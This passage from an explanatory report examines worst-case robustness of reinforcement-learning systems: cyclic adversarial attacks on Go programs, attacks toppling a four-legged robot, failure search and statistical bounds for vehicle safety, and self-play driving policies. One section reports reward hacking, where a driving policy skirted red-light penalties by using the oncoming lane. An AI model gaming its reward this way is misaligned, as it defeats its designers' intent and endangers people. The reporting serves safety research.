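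However, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The victims from rounds five, six and eight seemed to withstand the adversaries trained against them, but the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these victims were no more robust than the last one and that the earlier adversaries' training had stalled.

### A different network

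All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to cyclic attacks probably used convolutional networks. These process the board through small overlapping patches, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe that might fail for larger groups. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of the board directly, so they might avoid the problem.

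Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer from scratch, using only self-play games. After 563 GPU-days of training, it was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of compute, but they estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

An adapted version of the cyclic adversary beat the program in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games when the program used 512 visits. The program also misjudged cyclic positions on a board of 11 by 11 lines, so the size of the full board can't fully explain these errors.

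This rules out convolution as the only cause, though a deeper transformer or another design might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional one. The other possible causes are deep learning in general and self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration, so the program never learns a method for judging groups that also works for rings.

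In Zhou and Riis's Nim experiments, replacing the neural network with tables clearly improved the choice of moves. In Go, changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, but training against particular attacks stopped those attacks.

### Could enough attacks close the gap?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay prompted by the cyclic attack, raises the possibility of a "huge field of miscalibrations", in which someone can always train an adversary to use a new exploit, no matter how many problems developers fix. If there are only a few miscalibrations, however, developers can expect to remove them one by one.

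Several results suggest that more training could close the gaps. Every defence increased the computing needed for an attack, and training against any fixed attack took much less computing than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and propose looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing. Wang and colleagues also consider it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

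Every program that Tseng and colleagues defended still lost to a new adversary, and human experts could carry out several of the attacks. How much further training helps depends largely on how widely a program generalizes from each attack. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the room inside it, the safety of the enclosed stones and the number of moves each side needs for a capture. Suppose there were ten such features with two possibilities each, making 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of position. A program that learned one kind per round of training would still have more than 1,000 left after nine rounds, whereas one that learned the general rule would need only a few examples. The defended programs fell somewhere in between. They could handle earlier attacks and became harder to beat when they searched deeply, but they still lost to attacks that changed the ring slightly.

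Even a human novice who has heard how the attack works can defend against it, so a general rule exists and isn't difficult. Tseng and colleagues therefore see a failure to generalise, as well as too little variety in training. They suggest using a larger collection of attacks, trying the population-based and equilibrium-seeking methods that worked in StarCraft and Stratego, or letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack. The attacker would then face a changing opponent, whereas the victim networks in all these experiments were frozen.

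The results fit the distinction between average and worst-case performance. A Go program can play almost perfectly against copies of itself and still lose most of its games to an adversary trained with little compute, so the gap can be nearly closed under meaning (a) and wide open under meaning (c). It is also open under meaning (b), because ordinary legal moves lead to every one of these positions. The gap persisted through a very large amount of self-play and at least nine rounds of targeted correction, though the experiments can't show that it would remain after unlimited training.

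### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has kept changing since Tseng and colleagues tested its May 2024 network. Volunteers have contributed more than 100 million training games since late 2020, according to KataGo's training website. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which the site describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. In late August the project began switching its self-play to transformers. By mid-September the developers reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems.

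Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on these new networks. The earlier transformer experiment doesn't show whether they can resist it, because that program was much weaker and had no practice with cyclic positions. KataGo's published ratings don't show this either, because they come from about two million games between KataGo networks, and none of those networks is trained to build rings.

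The KataGo project was still working on known weaknesses in 2025. In a note on one privately tuned network, it warns that this network may fall behind the official ones on "certain blind spot or particular misevaluation fixes". On the same page, it describes Go networks in general as weaker in positions with very large groups or races to capture. Some large gaps did close with dedicated training. The official networks start to play nonsensically on boards with more than 30 lines per side, but a network that a volunteer trained for months on large boards beats them almost every time. However, a network tuned only for 9-by-9 boards has lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

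In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times reports that he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fighting.

### Adversaries beyond Go

In games where players share a goal, an adversary trained to find its partner's weaknesses can sabotage the game instead. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied agents that collect coins together. A simple adversary could always reduce the shared reward to zero by refusing to collect any coins, which reveals nothing about its partner. The paper therefore used a method that prevents this sabotage and makes the adversary play rationally.

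One agent trained through self-play earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 when paired with the rational adversary. The agent relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, and it failed when its partner did not. Like the humanoids that fell after taking over from another agent, it had learned a habit that worked only with partners trained in the same way. Further self-play would do little to change this habit, since the agent's copy always moves clockwise too.

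Finding such weaknesses depends heavily on how researchers set up the adversary. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for reinforcement-learning agents and tested each against 432 versions of one learned attack, which differed only in their training settings. The most damaging 5 per cent of attackers, about 22 for each defence, had little overlap from one defence to another.

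The paper also recommends looking at the worst outcomes separately from the average. If an agent scores 100 in 95 episodes and 0 in the other five, its average is 95, but the average over its worst 5 per cent of episodes is 0. Both figures depend on the attacker, so a developer who tests a new defence only with attackers tuned against an older one may get good results on both and miss a weakness that a freshly tuned attacker would find.

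## Robots and vehicles: searches for failures and operating records

Developers of robots and vehicles often support safety claims with a record of deliveries made or kilometres driven without a failure. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record and on whether the machine and its surroundings have stayed the same.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a warehouse robot jams with probability p on each delivery, independently of all the others. The chance that it completes n deliveries without a jam is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, a clean record is good evidence against that value. The largest value that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

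(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes n deliveries without a jam, the 95% upper confidence bound on its jam rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean deliveries, the robot may still jam in up to about 1 delivery in 100. A single jam during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

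The robot that always jams on plastic wrap fails in 1 out of 100,000 deliveries, so it has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test deliveries without a jam. To show that a retrained robot fails less often than that, the designers need 300,000 deliveries without a jam. If each robot makes 100 deliveries a day, 1,000 robots would finish in three days, but a single robot would need more than eight years.

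Even then, the designers would know little about wrap. The robots would meet it about three times, and getting through all three encounters without jamming is compatible with a jam rate of up to 63 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 300 encounters without a jam, or 30 million deliveries. The deliveries must also be independent. If the wrap comes from one careless supplier who is on holiday during the test, the record contains no information about wrap.

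Because serious road accidents are rare, autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, according to the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The rule of three gives a figure at the lower end of that range. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 14 years to cover that distance.

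Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent is harder still. It takes about 96 deaths, because chance can move a count that size by up to 20 per cent in either direction. At the same death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 9.6 billion miles, which would take them more than 400 years. Kalra and Paddock found that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so test driving alone couldn't prove safety before the cars went on sale. A larger fleet would need to drive the same number of miles but would finish sooner.

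### When the policy or the surroundings change

An operating record describes one policy in one setting. If the designers retrain the robot, its earlier deliveries are not trials of the new policy. Most behaviour may carry over, but Chen's simulated humanoid and Cheng and colleagues' language model each lost a skill during further training. A developer who retrains after every failure therefore restarts the count of deliveries, at least in part. Moving the robot to a warehouse with different packaging has a similar effect.

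*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes work on how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had in a vehicle. Its writer considers this more realistic than counting miles alone, because nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. But strong claims are still hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

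Suppose the warehouse robot either is completely cured or still jams once in 100,000 deliveries. A designer who gives the cure a 50 per cent chance should raise this to 73 per cent after 100,000 clean deliveries, and to 95 per cent after 300,000. A designer who starts at 90 per cent should reach 96 per cent after 100,000. If the first designer retrains the robot for another purpose after the 300,000 clean deliveries, with a 1 in 5 chance of bringing the fault back, confidence in the cure should drop from 95 to 76 per cent, even though the robot has not jammed.

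### Using weaker versions to find failures

Almost all of the time in random testing goes to situations that a good policy handles easily. A program that predicts where the policy will fail could save most of that time, but it needs examples of failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) took these examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often.

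The researchers studied a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. During training, they recorded each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. A neural network then learned from these records to estimate the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure of the final agent, they sampled many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range over five agents in brackets.

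| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one failure. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, so they could easily conclude that the humanoid never falls.

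A simpler search reruns the starts from which the agent failed during training. For most of the humanoid agents, this found a failure faster than random testing. But one agent had learned through training to handle all of those starts and still fell from others.

A search that favours dangerous starts finds failures more often than they would normally occur, so Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure to correct for this. If the program picks a certain start 100 times as often as it would normally occur, a failure from that start counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being picked. For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing.

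They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so those tests couldn't rank them. With the guided method, they picked a version more than three times as reliable. A developer who looked only at the random tests might have concluded that further training made no difference among those 36.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to earlier versions. This seems plausible for some persistent weaknesses. For instance, the cyclic attack on KataGo also worked on a much earlier version. But if late training creates a new kind of failure, or the agent forgets something it once did well, testing the earlier versions won't reveal the problem.

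### Concentrating traffic on critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would reveal the most about the car's safety. Ordinary training would learn this very slowly because almost every moment on the road is uneventful, so their method keeps only the critical moments in the training data. The test car then meets more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

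This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as normal driving. At that rate, 3,000 to 300,000 miles of testing would replace 300 million miles of normal driving. The team also used the method with a real car on test tracks, where augmented reality supplied the other traffic.

The car under test ran Autoware, an existing driving program, so the experiment shows a faster way to find failures but doesn't measure the safety of a driver trained by reinforcement learning. The method also finds only the crashes that its simulated traffic can cause.

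### Attacks on walking robots

The ANYmal is a four-legged robot that can walk with a neural-network controller trained in simulation. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained adversaries to make it fall. The first test used a simple controller that can't see the terrain. The robot walked slowly across flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, in each horizontal direction.

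The trained adversary made the robot fall every time. Four standard tests with random or fixed pushes of the same strength caused no falls in 1,000 trials, so by the rule of three, the failure rate under such pushes is at most 0.3 per cent.

People rarely found the weakness either. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick. Three succeeded, with attacks that took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, whereas an adversary under similar limits needed 1.4 seconds. Training a similar controller with random pushes made the robot harder to topple but did not protect it from a trained adversary.

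The second controller was much more robust and had served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could alter the robot's movement commands, falsify its orientation readings by up to 3 degrees, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. In simulation, any two of these together could make the robot fall, but none was enough alone. On stairs, the adversary first turned the robot into a position where a small disturbance would be enough to make it fall, then toppled it. The cyclic adversary steers KataGo towards a ring in a similar way.

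Some of these disturbances are realistic. On a flat indoor floor, the real robot's estimate of its orientation was already sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees. The researchers therefore tried the attack on the physical machine, using only the commands and the orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. As the simulator had predicted, the robot stayed upright with errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, and they had to stop that test before the robot hit the ground.

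They then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that the robot would face the learned attack instead of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries failed to topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost balance, and followed commands about as accurately as before.

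No defence in Go worked this well, since a new adversary beat every defended program. One possible reason is that the robot's attacker had less freedom, because the researchers limited how large each disturbance could be and how fast it could change.

But an experiment with the simple controller shows how such a defence can fail. The first adversary could push the robot only towards one side. After the controller had trained against these pushes, a new adversary that could push both ways made it fall again, mainly by pushing towards the other side. Retraining had fixed the weakness to the attacks it included. The researchers knew which attacks they had left out, but a designer outside such an experiment may not.

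An attack can also fail because of how the adversary was trained. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for reducing the robot's reward, it did not make the robot fall. They explain that most of the robot's reward depends on details such as following commands accurately, so this approach encourages the adversary to make the robot walk badly. The attacks succeeded only with a reward designed around falling. Each training run also tended to settle on one strategy, so a single run can't show that no others exist.

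### A simulated driver with 17.5 years between incidents

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that sheer scale can remove failures. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, places up to 150 road users on one of eight maps, and a single neural network controls them all. In one training run of less than ten days, the network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take one driver 9,500 years.

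Some skills appeared only late in the run. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a motorway to merge into one. The researchers ran it 100 times at each of several stages of training, with these results:

| Steps of experience | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Began to merge, but usually failed from the leftmost lane |
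| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the left |
| 100 billion | All got through reliably, without incidents |

The failures in the left lane were still there after 10 billion steps of training but were gone after 100 billion, so someone who stopped at 10 billion might have thought they were permanent. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps.

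Besides the amount of driving, two training choices contributed by giving the policy more practice with unusual events than a longer run of orderly traffic would have. As the drivers improved, ordinary traffic made up most of their experience, so the training program discarded up to 80 per cent of the data and kept the moments where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. The simulator also gave each road user a random driving style, so some ran red lights and a few were willing to drive against the traffic.

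In a long simulated test, the trained policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is loose, because every driver in the simulation was a copy of the policy with settings that put safety first, and the vehicles responded more predictably than in training. The result supports meaning (a), that the average failure rate can become very low, but it doesn't establish a limit on the harm a reckless driver or a deliberate attacker could cause.

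A policy with this average could still always crash in some rare situation. If that situation occurred once in 10 million kilometres, it would cause less than a third of all incidents. At the same frequency, the policy would have met it about 160 times in training.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on them. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers reviewed each one and blamed invalid starting positions or sensor noise for nine, pedestrians who walked into the car for four, and other drivers who ignored traffic lights for two. In Waymax, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one in 8,800 scenarios. The developers made these judgements themselves, but they published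 videos of the failures.

As real driving errors became rare, even extremely rare simulator bugs could account for most of the recorded collisions and departures from the road. During development, most of the remaining departures involved thin gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, which were errors in the map files. The team had to watch videos of these events and fix the bugs one by one, which improved both training and benchmark results. At this level of reliability, a failure count depends on the quality of the simulator as well as the driver.

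Variety in training matters as well as distance driven. GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps, as *TerraZero* (2026) notes. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by self-play on different numbers of maps and tested them among cars that followed a standard traffic model. With 10 maps, the policy caused a collision in 42.8 per cent of tests. This fell to 28.9 per cent with 100 maps, 5.8 per cent with 1,000 and 3.2 per cent with 10,000. With 50,000 maps the rate was 3.8 per cent, so the last fivefold increase did not measurably reduce the collisions the policy caused, though total collisions still fell.

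### Failures that more practice can't fix

The left-lane failures in GIGAFLOW came from too little practice. The situation existed in the simulator, the reward penalised failure, and more experience solved the problem. In an attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, several failures had other causes.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a detailed map of the city. The networks scored 29 and 30 points out of 100 on the test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, compared with 93 for the GIGAFLOW policy. Each had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's network and had driven for the equivalent of only 57 or 630 years, so scale may explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore watched recordings of the failures to find their causes.

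Sisask and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent of the red-light violations they inspected were *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars that crossed it. The policy learned to drive round the line through the oncoming lane. More training would not discourage this manoeuvre, because the simulator did not penalise it. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

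The other 84 per cent occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, but the training simulator didn't, so the policy was following the rules it had learned.

The researchers left light poles out of the policy's input because CARLA represents each pole as a box that extends over the road. The policy occasionally hit them. More training can't teach a policy to avoid a particular pole if nothing in its input indicates that the pole is there.

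The warehouse robot has the same problem if its simulator contains no plastic wrap. It will never encounter any in training, whether it trains for 10 million episodes or 10 trillion. The robot may still cope if it has learned to avoid something similar. Wu and colleagues' drone, for example, flew through moving gaps after training only on stationary ones. But we can't tell from the robot's score in the simulator whether it will cope with plastic wrap. A search for failures inside the same simulator can't find the problem either, however efficient it is.

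Designers can prepare for some differences they can't model exactly. Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each simulated vehicle responded to steering and acceleration, and hid the variation from the policy. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way. But the designers had to anticipate that the response might differ.

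Vision is a larger omission. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that earlier self-play drivers worked only from lists of objects and road features, not camera images. Its own policy learns from simulated images, but through a method other than reinforcement learning. GIGAFLOW adds some noise and hides some road users, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that it largely leaves out perception, and that no claims can be made about the physical world until there are methods to transfer the policy there. The Tartu policies rely on perfect knowledge of all nearby vehicles, even those behind a wall.

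People also behave differently from copies of the policy, which *SPACeR* (2025) identifies as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. In Tartu, the researchers set up 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and one on a side road that was supposed to give way. The copies never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way lines changed the outcome only once. The copies relied on a shared habit rather than the traffic rule, like the coin-collecting agents that always moved clockwise around each other. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

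### Evidence from physical machines

A physical test includes all the hazards present, even those nobody thought of, but it provides far fewer trials. A robot arm that attempts a task once a minute, day and night, needs 208 days for 300,000 attempts. Twenty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, and 100 in a row with a rate as high as 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, an arm working at the same pace would fail 43 times a day, so a perfect score in a laboratory doesn't rule out frequent failures in a factory.

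Showing that a failure exists takes much less evidence than showing that none remain. Shi and colleagues found their attack in simulation, where trials are easy to run, and needed only a brief test on the physical robot to confirm it. Ruling out every such attack would require an argument about all possible disturbances. Their defence worked on the physical robot, but that result covers only the kinds and sizes of disturbance they tried.

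Operating records from road vehicles could eventually provide far more trials, but they are relevant here only if reinforcement learning trained the policy that was driving. Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the company's use of self-play to prepare autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous interactions that a driver may not meet in years on the road. Testing whether that training closes the gap would require data on how far each version of the policy drove, how many times it met those interactions, and how many times it failed.
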